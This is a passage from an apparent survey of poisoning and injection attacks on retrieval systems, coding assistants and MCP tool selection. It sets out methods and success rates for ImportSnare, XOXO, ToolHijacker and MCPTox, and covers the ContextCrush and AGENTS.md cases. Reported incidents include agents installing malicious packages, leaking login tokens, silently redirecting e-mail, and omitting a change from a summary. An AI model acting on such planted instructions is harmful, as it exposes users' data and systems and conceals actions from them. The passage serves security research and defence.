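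The table leaves out replies that the judge marked as uncertain. When the judge and the human labels both gave a definite verdict, they agreed on 64 of 69 replies. The judge was much less useful for testing whether the defences preserve correct answers, because it could not determine whether the answer was right in 147 of 200 TrustRAG replies to HotpotQA questions without an attack. All the defences were adaptations, and the answering model was Llama-3-8B, from 2024, so the figures don't necessarily apply to the original systems or to stronger models.

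### Using several defences together

Defenders could combine filters, and the evidence partly supports this because filters fail in different situations. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the retrieval scores of the texts. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted text per question and none of the 96 with five. A single planted text tends to score well above the clean ones, but when planted texts fill all five places, there are no clean scores to compare them with. TrustRAG's filter has the opposite weakness, so the two might work well together.

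Perplexity and clustering filters can also complement each other. When Kumar and Sahaym padded their medical texts with shuffled words, TrustRAG's clustering filter missed 82.7% of them, but the perplexity filter caught them all. When the padding was ordinary prose, TrustRAG missed 78.1% and the perplexity filter missed 36.1%. Together, the two filters would have missed between 14% and 36%, depending on how much their misses overlapped. But the perplexity filter would have added nothing on PoisonedRAG's own texts. Each additional filter also blocks some clean texts.

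A filter can also remove some planted texts before a vote. Suppose three of the five texts about the lighthouse are planted and the two clean ones give the right year, so the right year would lose the vote 2 to 3. It wins if the filter removes at least two planted texts and keeps both clean ones. If the filter keeps both clean texts and catches each planted text independently with the 80.9% probability that RAGuard achieved on the original PoisonedRAG texts, the right year wins about 90% of the time. With the 23.7% that RAGuard achieved on texts without the question, this falls to 14%. Similar texts will also tend to escape a filter together, so combining defences doesn't make up for a filter that has passed only an easy test.

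Restricting who can add texts doesn't require recognising poison, and it can make the certificate's assumption credible. If a system retrieves at most one text from each verified source, an attacker must control a separate source for each planted text that is retrieved. In a company's internal collection, where every text has a named author, one dishonest employee can then get only one text retrieved, the case Xiang and colleagues certified. The rule protects much less on the open web, where one person can register ten domains.

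## Poisoned code and documentation that coding assistants retrieve

The completion models of 2020 based their suggestions on what they had learned in training, so an attacker who wanted insecure suggestions had to poison the training code or the weights. Before writing a function, newer assistants may also retrieve related project files, examples from a code collection and pages from a library's manual, and add them to the model's context. An attacker who can write to any of these sources may get an unaltered model to write insecure code.

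*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven major coding assistants. All of them gathered context automatically, and none let developers view, limit or log it. Assistants typically combine this context into one text that doesn't show who wrote which part.

As with a planted encyclopedia text, the retriever must select the planted code and the model must follow it. But the harm can go beyond misinforming a reader, because the code that the model writes can be run. Programs rely on packages, which programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model names a package that belongs to the attacker, installing it can give the attacker control of the computer, even if every other line of the program is correct.

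Similarity is also a less reliable guide with code than with prose. Suppose two functions let users download a log file. One first checks that the file is in the log folder. The other only removes stray spaces from the file's name, so an outsider can fetch files from other folders. The functions share almost all their text, so a retriever will probably score them about equally.

### Manuals that recommend the attacker's package

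Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, tried to make models import a package of the attacker's choice. The attacker adds two things to a manual page or code example. The first is a short string of meaningless characters that helps the page get retrieved. A program tunes the string to sample questions, much as Zhong and colleagues tuned whole passages, and chooses where to put it. The second is a comment next to the line that imports a well-known library, recommending the attacker's package as a safer or better replacement. The researchers had several models write such comments, translated them into eight languages and kept the version that made a small local model most likely to name the package.

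They used 80% of a set of real programming questions to prepare the documents and the other 20% to test them. The model read ten retrieved documents per question, and an attack succeeded if the generated code imported the attacker's package. The table gives results for four of the six target models, all released by early 2025.

| Library imitated | Attacker's package name | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
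|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | Adds "safe" | 67.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas (Python) | Adds a version number | 36.0% | 38.4% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| seaborn (Python) | Adds "malware" | 53.3% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| requests (Python) | Misspelling | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | A known malicious package | 63.3% | 67.3% | 46.9% | 95.9% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | Adds "safe" | 10.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

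The paper's summary gives success rates of over 50% for matplotlib and seaborn, but for matplotlib only one of the six models had a rate that high. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests there were only 15 test questions. Still, several models recommended a package with "malware" in its name, so the name evidently had little effect on their recommendations. Misspelt names succeeded least often, perhaps because models correct typing errors.

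The poisoned share of the collection understates the scale of the attack. For matplotlib, only 0.15% of the collection was poisoned, but poisoned documents filled an average of 7.4 of the ten places in the context. For the JavaScript libraries, they filled fewer than three, which may explain the low success rates there better than the researchers' suggestion that JavaScript has more ways to import a package. The attack also depends on the retriever. When the victim and the attacker used different retrievers, the success rate for pandas on GPT-4o-mini fell from 36% to between 1% and 30%.

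### One vulnerable example for each task

ImportSnare changes which package a program uses, while *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) plants faults in the generated code. Other researchers had previously put existing vulnerable programs into a collection, but such programs seldom match the user's task. In CodePoisonRAG, the attacker guesses a likely task, takes sound code that performs it, and reintroduces a particular weakness, as in the log-file example, then adds a comment claiming that the code is safe.

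The researchers made 85 such samples in Java and C, covering ten types of weakness, and added them to 12,053 clean ones. The attacker had no access to the victim's system and planted only one sample per task. An attack counted as successful if the planted sample was among the three that the model read and the generated code contained the chosen weakness. The last column gives the results with CodeGuarder, a defence that also retrieves security advice and adds it to the prompt.

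| Model | Attacks that succeeded | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 | 60 of 85 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 | 51 of 85 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 | 34 of 85 |

All 85 samples reached the context, as expected when each test question described what its sample did. They also reached it when the researchers reworded the questions. On 50 unrelated programming tasks, poisoned samples reached the context eight times and caused the weakness six times.

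Code Llama, a model from 2023, still produced the weakness in 25 of 85 cases when the researchers replaced the poisoned samples with secure versions. The poison therefore accounts for roughly 54 of the attack's 79 successes. The attack succeeded 77 times without the false safety comments, so they contributed little.

Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the weakness. Qwen's code scored 0.594 for similarity to the poisoned samples but only 0.169 for similarity to the sound originals. If each poisoned sample differed from its original in a single step, the two scores would be close. Many of the poisoned samples were probably rewritten more heavily than the paper's illustrations suggest, and they may have suited the test questions better than the originals did.

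### Renaming a variable

The samples in CodePoisonRAG are insecure, so a reviewer could in principle reject them. In XOXO, which Štorek and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, the changed code works exactly as before. The attacker contributes to the victim's project and only renames a variable or function in a file that the assistant is likely to read. A model should ignore such a change, but it sometimes writes different code as a result.

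To find a name with the right effect, the attacker reproduces the victim's prompt and tries alternatives. The search is guided by the model's confidence, which is the average log-probability of the tokens in its output y, given the context c:

α(c) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model's confidence tends to be lower when it generates wrong code. The researchers found that combining two changes that each lower confidence usually lowers it further, so their program combines the most promising changes first.

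The experiments covered eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt contained a programming task and three randomly chosen solved problems, and the attacker could change names only in the solved problems. On two sets of simple tasks, the attack made an average of 83.67% of previously correct answers fail at least one test. On a third set, an average of 52.26% of previously secure answers still worked but failed a security test. The paper's headline figure of 73.20% is the average over the three sets, so it mostly reflects ordinary bugs.

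These rates count the best result of many attempts. An attack took 20 to 501 queries on average for bugs and roughly 2,900 to 5,900 for vulnerabilities. Trying names without the confidence score worked almost as well, within 8.79 percentage points on the bug tests, so much of the success comes from trying many names. The attacker also tuned the names to the exact prompt used in the test. In a real project, the victim might have other files open or word the request differently, and Štorek and colleagues don't claim that a successful change will always work under those conditions.

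The attack also worked on a real product, GitHub Copilot. In a test web application, shortening the name of one shared setting made Copilot write a database search open to SQL injection, where it had previously written a safe one. The attack still worked when the change was in another file. The researchers reported this to GitHub, and their later tests suggest that GitHub has fixed this particular case.

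### Correct code that costs more to generate

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAINCODE*, left the program's function alone and attacked the cost of producing it. A model stops writing when it produces a special end token. If it had a constant 1% chance of stopping after each token, it would write 100 tokens on average, and halving that chance would double the length. The attacker adds a meaningless string to code samples in the collection and adjusts it to lower the average probability of the end token:

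L = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(end)

N is the number of generated tokens and pᵢ(end) is the probability of stopping at position i. A second term encourages varied output, and a constraint keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to normal. Since the attacker doesn't know the user's request, a language model generates a plausible one for each sample. The attacked model usually writes a working function followed by others that the user didn't request.

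The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, all from 2024 or earlier, on two sets of tasks. In RepoEval the model completes a function in an existing project, and in Odex it solves short, separate problems. Each cell gives the value before and after the attack.

| Model and tasks | Tokens written | Time | Energy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen, RepoEval | 457 / 995 | 22 s / 41 s | 5.5 kJ / 8.2 kJ | 29.9% / 28.4% |
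| DeepSeek-Coder, RepoEval | 314 / 1,024 | 15 s / 43 s | 3.3 kJ / 8.5 kJ | 33.1% / 31.9% |
| CodeQwen, Odex | 37 / 866 | 2 s / 36 s | 0.5 kJ / 7.5 kJ | 15.3% / 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, Odex | 83 / 890 | 4 s / 36 s | 0.7 kJ / 8.1 kJ | 31.5% / 31.1% |

The summary's figures, an 85% rise in time and a 49% rise in energy, come from the first row and are close to the smallest increases in the experiment. The researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and DeepSeek-Coder almost always reached the cap on RepoEval, so a higher cap might have allowed more waste. A lower cap would offer protection but would also cut off long programs that users want.

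An attacker needs a model's weights to compute the string. Strings made for one of the four models also lengthened the output of the others, though usually by less. It is unknown whether such strings would also affect the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

### ContextCrush and the AGENTS.md file

These four attacks are experiments. Two security firms have also reported problems in tools that programmers use every day, but only one report concerns a malicious file found on someone's computer.

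Context7, a service from Upstash, supplies coding assistants with current library documentation through MCP. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 has more than 8 million downloads. According to SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants*, anyone who registered a library with the service could attach instructions for AI assistants, which Context7 passed on unchecked. Researchers at Noma Labs found the flaw and called it ContextCrush. An assistant that requested the library's documentation could receive instructions to send out stored passwords and delete files.

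The flaw has an official public vulnerability record from August 2026, but the record credits Noma's researcher and isn't evidence that anyone else repeated the attack. Press reports called the flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *context7 prompt injection via custom ai instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. That score assumes no damage to Context7 itself and serious damage to the systems connected to it. According to PointGuard AI, Upstash responded by adding filters, and nobody had confirmed a real attack when the flaw became public.

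The second report involves AGENTS.md, a text file in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project. As with a skill, the agent is supposed to follow it. In October 2026, the firm Forever Security said that its software had stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there. Websites can save files to that folder without permission, and the warnings that appear before a downloaded program runs don't apply to text files.

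Forever then ran its own tests, in which a user started OpenAI's Codex in that folder and gave it any task. Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts, changing its own settings, which apply to every project on the computer, and installing the package. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the package, and the firm ran the real one only once, on an isolated machine. Codex follows such a file only in folders it trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

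Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to manipulate, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. In about half of their attempts, Claude Code redirected its traffic to their server, which exposed the user's login token. The researchers could then use that user's account.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration in which a web page saved a harmless file. This supports the account of how such a file could arrive, but the customer's case and both success rates come only from a firm that sells protection for AI agents. The firm also says that half of its customers at least occasionally start an agent in the Downloads folder.

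Forever's researchers believe that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents work as designed (TechRadar, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*). NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a related attack, in which testers built a malicious library that wrote its own AGENTS.md file. The file made Codex slow a program down and leave the change out of its summary. In response, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a malicious library. This is a fair answer to NVIDIA, whose attacker could already run code on the machine, but it doesn't cover the Downloads case, where the attacker starts with only a text file.

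### Checking packages, generated code and context

A company can refuse to install any package that isn't on an approved list. This should stop ImportSnare whatever the manual contains, but Ye and colleagues only discussed the idea. They worry that such lists would make models even more likely to suggest a few popular libraries. That seems a minor drawback for a company, although someone also has to maintain the list.

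Checking only that a package exists is a much weaker defense, because an attacker can create the package. In an experiment covered by TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers examined 8,265 files that websites publish for AI agents. In 120 of them, they found references to unregistered packages or domains, which were ordinary mistakes rather than poisoning. The researchers registered some of these names, and within an hour a Fortune 500 company's systems had installed one of their packages.

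Scanners that look for faults in generated code don't help against a bad package. With matplotlib as the target, the scanner Bandit found an average of 0.10 security problems per program when the manuals were poisoned and 0.13 when they were clean. Ye and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 to look for signs of the attack. It did better with the whole prompt than with the finished code, but still missed many cases. Checking every prompt is also expensive.

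Scanning works better on the faults in CodePoisonRAG because they are well-known weaknesses, but the results depend on the checker. When two language models examined the same Qwen-generated programs for a named weakness, one found it in 80% of them and the other in all of them. Faults caused by XOXO are even harder to detect, because the generated code usually just lacks a check, and a scanner has to determine that the check was necessary.

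Malicious instructions in retrieved text are hard to detect. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test with 500 README files, the setup guides that come with software projects. Agents followed planted instructions to send out private data in up to 85% of cases. Simple scanners raised many false alarms because genuine setup guides are full of commands. AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed some attacks, especially in linked pages. Fifteen people read three files each, and none identified the malicious instruction.

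Štorek and colleagues suggest recording where each piece of context came from, but they did not test this. Such a record wouldn't prevent XOXO, whose attacker is an accepted contributor, but it would let a company trace a bad suggestion to the change behind it. Štorek and colleagues did test retraining models on examples of the attack, but the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time. A company can set up alerts for unexpected changes to instruction files, as NVIDIA recommends, and require a person to approve changes to an agent's settings. Claude Code normally asks for such approval, but the user still has to recognise that a routine-looking change is hostile.

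## Tool descriptions written to win the agent's choice

A publisher manipulates tool selection by writing a tool's name, description or parameters so that an agent calls it instead of a suitable rival. A RAG system can draw on several documents for one answer, but an agent usually needs only one tool for a job. If five tools can report the weather, only the publisher of the chosen tool receives the user's request and any fee.

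When the agent first searches a library of tools, the attacker has to meet the same two conditions as with a planted document. The retriever must put the tool on the shortlist, and the model must then pick it:

P(called) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen | retrieved)

The last term is the probability that the model picks the tool once it is on the shortlist. Suppose 100 people ask about the weather in different words, and the retriever shortlists five tools each time. A description that contains only an order to choose the tool has little in common with the requests, so the tool might be shortlisted 30 times and picked in 27 of those, for a success rate of 0.30 × 0.90 = 27%. With a plain, accurate description, the tool might be shortlisted 98 times but picked only a fifth of the time, because the other four tools are equally suitable. Its success rate would be about 20%. With a description that both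 matches the requests and orders the model to choose the tool, it might be shortlisted 95 times and picked in 85% of those cases, for a success rate of about 81%.

If the host lists every connected tool in the model's context, the model always sees the attacker's tool (P(retrieved) = 1), and the attack then depends only on whether the model chooses it. To get the tool listed, the attacker first has to persuade someone to connect to the server that provides it.

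### ToolHijacker

ToolHijacker, which Shi and colleagues published in April 2025, uses a single tool document to target both retrieval and the model's choice of tool. The attacker picks a task, such as weather forecasts, but doesn't know how users will phrase their requests, which retriever and model the agent uses, or how many tools the retriever passes on. The attacker therefore develops the document on a substitute system, using five invented requests and a set of invented rival tools.

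The description has two parts, an idea borrowed from PoisonedRAG. The first part, R, gets the document retrieved, and the second, S, is meant to make the agent choose the tool. In the simpler version of the attack, a language model writes R as a summary of what a tool would have to do to satisfy all five requests. A language model then proposes variants of S. The attacker tries each variant on the substitute model, keeps the best and repeats until one gets the tool chosen for all five requests or the rounds run out. The other version calculates the wording from the internals of an open retriever and an open model.

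For each of two public tool libraries, the researchers chose seven tasks and wrote 100 requests per task. The eight target models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024 or earlier. In cells with two figures or ranges, the first is for the simpler version and the second for the calculated one.

| | MetaTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Benign tools in the library | 199 | 9,650 |
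| Correct choice without an attack, eight models | 98–100% | 87–98% |
| Malicious tool among the five retrieved | 100% / 100% | 95.14% / 97.29% |
| Malicious tool chosen, eight models | 83–100% / 79–100% | 78–93% / 70–96% |
| Malicious tool chosen, GPT-4o | 96.43% / 91.86% | 85.14% / 84.43% |

The probability that the agent chooses a retrieved tool is the GPT-4o figure divided by the retrieval rate. For the simpler version on ToolBench, this is 85.14 / 95.14, or 89%.

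Shi and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, on one MetaTool task with GPT-4o. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Description (simpler version) | Retrieved | Chosen | Chosen when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and S | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| R only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| S only | 65% | 63% | 97% |

S and R have clearly separate roles here, but less so in the calculated version. In that version, S alone got the tool onto the shortlist 99% of the time but won only 16% of the calls, so getting the model to choose the tool evidently required R as well. Cruder attacks mostly failed. Simply ordering the model to select the tool worked on GPT-4o 4% of the time on MetaTool and 27% on ToolBench.

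The defences did little to stop the attack. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data, but the attack succeeded in 87% to nearly 100% of cases. Shi and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that stay on the subject of the task and contain no jarring command. Known-answer detection asks a model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows, which should fail if an injected instruction distracts the model. It missed all 28 malicious documents. A perplexity filter caught one, and a version that checks short stretches of text caught six. The detection rates are rough because the 28 documents cover both libraries and both versions of the attack, with only seven for each combination.

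### The effect of a single sentence

ToolHijacker optimises its wording, but a publisher can win many calls with much less effort. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from 258 test cases, each pairing a user's request with one suitable tool. They added a copy of the tool, changed only the copy's description, and counted how often the model called each one correctly. A model could call both.

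They ran every test in both orders because the order of the tools strongly affects which one a model calls. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second tool. The table shows how many correct calls the edited tool received for each correct call to the original, averaged over both orders.

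| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Instruction to call it whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Both of these | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Example of use | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Claim that Google developed it | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Several edits combined | 12.19 | 11.22 |

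In a larger test, ten models chose the tool whose description included the sentence combining the claim and the instruction in 81.8% of cases, and the tool with the original description in 7.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, correctly called the promoted tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. Combining several edits was less effective across the ten models than it had been on the first two, with the edited tool chosen in 56.3% of cases and the original in 18.3%.

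These models date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer ones in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They compared ordinary variations in documentation, so their results don't show whether boasting still works as well. But they do show that small details still decide between tools that do the same thing. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing tool i as

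P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

where xᵢ is 1 if the tool has one version of a detail and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of that detail and γᵢ the effect of the tool's place in the list. Among the statistically clear results, the median size of the effect was 1.48 for server names and 3.82 for parameters. An effect of 1.48 multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 4, and one of 3.82 multiplies them by about 46.

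For example, two e-mail tools differed only in the name of the recipient parameter. When one tool called it `to` and the other `recipient_id`, the models chose the second tool in 1–10% of trials. When the second tool used `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35–51%. The models probably took `recipient_id` to mean an internal number, while the user had supplied an e-mail address. A publisher could therefore gain calls through parameter names alone, and a filter that looks for promotional language would not detect this. An honest publisher could also lose calls because of a poorly chosen name and not notice.

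### Name collision and preference manipulation

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to get an agent to choose a malicious tool, using real tools connected through MCP. In name collision, the attacker gives the malicious tool nearly the same name as the tool the user needs, for instance by adding a version number. In preference manipulation, the attacker puts a promotional sentence before the copied description.

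The benchmark doesn't report how often these tricks won the choice by themselves. It combines each with a second attack that starts once the agent has called the tool, and counts only cases in which both succeed. The measured rate is therefore

P(called) × P(second attack works | called)

When combined with a false error message as the second attack, name collision (giving the tool a similar name) succeeded in 14.62% of cases on average across ten models, and preference manipulation (adding a promotional sentence) succeeded in 30.38%. Because the second attack was the same in both, the promotional sentence was probably about twice as effective as the similar name at getting the agent to call the tool.

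A model can choose the promoted tool often and still have a low combined rate. The attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 1.25% of cases when the promoted tool returned a false error with instructions, and in 86.25% when the tool asked for information it didn't need. GPT-5 must have called the promoted tool at least that often in the second test, so its low rate in the first probably came from ignoring the false error.

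GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse pattern, with 50% for the false error and 5% for the unneeded information. It supplied such information in 95% of cases without a rival tool, so the extra parameter may have made it less likely to choose the promoted tool. That would fit Li and colleagues' later finding that parameters affect the choice.

### When advertising becomes poisoning

Researchers disagree on whether promoting a working tool in its description is an attack. For example, a publisher might describe a weather tool as fast, reliable and popular with experts, and a user whose agent chooses it gets a correct forecast and loses no data.

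Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, treat promotional tool descriptions as an attack. Their attacker runs a paid server and wants to take revenue from competitors. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite tool descriptions in four advertising styles, then tone them down until they no longer looked suspicious. Each promoted tool competed with five others that did the same job. Averaged over the four styles, GPT-4o chose the promoted tool 22% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92%, with the other three models in between. The researchers compare these rates with a chance rate of 17%, which assumes that the order of the tools makes no difference. Position may explain part of the result, given the order effects that Faghih and colleagues found.

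The style that imitates expert advice was the most effective, and four of the five models chose tools described this way 95–100% of the time. Language models asked to flag suspicious descriptions flagged none in this style, although they flagged 10% of the original descriptions.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, is stricter still. Its examples of preference manipulation include the words "recommended" and "fastest", which are common in honest marketing. Faghih and colleagues see their edits both as a practical way for developers to promote tools and as evidence that current protocols are exploitable. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, model an attacker who gets the agent to call a tool as a step towards further harm, such as access to private data.

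The broad definition of poisoning, planting data to change a model's behaviour, doesn't establish whether descriptions written to win the agent's choice count as poisoning, because every tool description is meant to influence that choice. MCP's own guidance recommends including examples of use, and it would be odd to call this poisoning, even though such examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's calls by 60% relative to the original tool.

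Falsehood and unauthorised instructions are better criteria for poisoning. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, the two tools were identical, so the claim that one was the most effective was false. The instruction to call that tool whenever possible was a prompt injection, since a publisher has no authority to tell the user's agent which tool to prefer. An invented expert endorsement also counts as poisoning under these criteria. A true statement that 100,000 people use a tool is advertising, even if it diverts calls from a better one. Vague praise such as "reliable" is harder to classify because it is difficult to disprove.

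Advertising law relies heavily on disclosure, which works poorly when only the model reads the text. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads for Agents* that US and EU rules assume people see an advertisement next to its label. In their census of 101,363 open MCP servers, 0.57% showed evidence of advertising. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected had an explicit label, and the user sees that label only if the model passes it on. These ads were paid items in tool results, but users are no more likely to see tool descriptions written to win the agent's choice.

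*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the term "preference manipulation attacks", argues that economic incentives could lead most publishers to use these attacks, making tool ecosystems less useful for everyone. But when Wang and colleagues tested a market in which six of eight tools had manipulative descriptions, three of the five models chose a plainly described tool every time, and their explanations cited a preference for the most straightforward one. The test covered only tools that report the time, so it is weak evidence that manipulative descriptions become counterproductive when many tools use them.

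### Information from someone other than the publisher

Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They suggest, but did not test, giving models a record of how each tool has performed. Other agents would supply the data, and a trusted third party or a decentralised system would combine it.

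Such a record would let the model check a claim that a tool is the most effective, but it would favour established publishers. Suppose one tool has succeeded in 190 of 200 calls and a new one in 3 of 3. The new tool has the better record, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends down to 29%. An agent that always chose the proven tool would never find out whether the new one was better. Publishers could also fake usage, and a success rate wouldn't reveal that a tool returns accurate forecasts while copying the user's data.

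If a third party wrote the descriptions, publishers could no longer add praise or instructions to them. But list position might then determine which tool the agent picks, as it largely did when Faghih and colleagues gave both tools the same description. Position also affects newer models. In one test by Li and colleagues, two tools for placing an order differed only in their server or tool names, and all five models picked the first in 92–100% of trials. A host that used neutral descriptions would also need to shuffle the list or rank it by measured quality, and to deal with parameter names, since the publisher normally chooses those.

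Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard set of fields for paid content in tool results. The fields would name the advertiser, state why the item appears and show where its link leads. The application could display them regardless of what the model wrote. The server's operator would still fill them in, but applications and tool directories could check them against the links, which often contain an affiliate code or a redirect.

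When models have relevant facts about tools, they can give those facts more weight than the tools' order in a list. Li and colleagues gave five models two e-mail tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second person. When a request called for a copy, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even if it came second. But when that tool used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53–67% of trials, although it was still the only one that could do what the user asked.

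## Tool descriptions that carry instructions to the agent

A tool description can also contain instructions to do something other than use the tool. An agent can follow these instructions without ever calling the tool, so the attacker doesn't have to make it choose that tool over similar ones. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the name "tool poisoning attack" for this in its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. Researchers have since extended the name to attacks through parameters and tool results.

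The attack relies on the model receiving a tool's full description while many applications show the user only the tool's name or a short summary. Invariant Labs demonstrated it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first test, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions to read two private files and put their contents in an extra parameter. One file held login details for other MCP servers, and the other held a key for logging in to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent both files to the tool's server along with the numbers.

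### How one server's description changes the use of another's tools

The first test worked only because the agent called the malicious tool. For the second, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending e-mail and a malicious one with another adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false technical rule that all e-mail had to go to a certain address for forwarding.

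1. The host put the descriptions from both servers into the model's context.
2. The user asked the agent to send an e-mail to a particular person.
3. The model correctly chose the trusted e-mail tool but entered the attacker's address as the recipient.
4. The host passed the call to the trusted server, which sent the message.

The malicious server received no call, so a log of its activity would be empty. The only trace was the recipient's address in the call to the trusted tool, and the agent didn't mention the change to the user.

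The software developer Simon Willison described this in 2025 as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without the authority to do something gets a program with that authority to do it for them. The trusted server worked as intended. MCP doesn't limit a description to its own tool, and the model receives a rule about e-mail in the same form whether it comes from the e-mail tool or from a tool that adds numbers.

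A company that sells protection for agents ran these two demonstrations on one application. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

### Tests on 45 real servers

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested the attack in August 2025 with 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it produced. The paper reports 1,348 malicious cases, but its breakdown adds up to 1,497, and Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, quote the total as 1,312.

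The cases use three methods. Some poisoned tools offer what the user wants, such as the current time, but their descriptions include an instruction to do something else first. Others are falsely described as a background check that must run before an ordinary operation, such as creating a file. The rest change a parameter in a legitimate call, as in the e-mail test.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, because it is easier to notice. These calls made up 18.9% of all failures, so some models counted as resisting had still followed part of the malicious description. The success rate also leaves out invalid replies.

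The researchers tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ran four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Changing a parameter had the highest average success rate of any attack type, at 46.7%, perhaps because the model still calls the tool that the user's request requires.

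Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the malicious text. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training aimed at harmful content doesn't cover this attack, since reading a file or sending an e-mail is harmless in itself. One result suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned to resist conspicuous instructions. When the researchers put a tag before the instruction to mark it as important, the success rate of attacks that changed parameters fell from 47.7% to 6.4% on that model. Across all settings, however, the tag made attacks slightly more successful.

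An instruction that works in a tool's output may fail in a tool's description. Wang and colleagues put malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for injections in tool results, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these instructions succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the instructions written for MCPTox. A tool result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, while a description has been there from the start. A malicious description therefore has to specify when its instruction applies, and giving a plausible reason for the instruction also helps.

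### Whether abler models are more vulnerable

Wang and colleagues claim that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their ability to follow instructions. Their results for Qwen3, a family of open models, allow a comparison by size and by reasoning.

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
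| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack's success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. This makes sense, since the model has to connect a rule in one tool's description with a request involving another tool, and a model that works through its context step by step is more likely to make that connection. The figures don't support the claim that larger models are more vulnerable, because the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the smallest one, and the 235-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter one.

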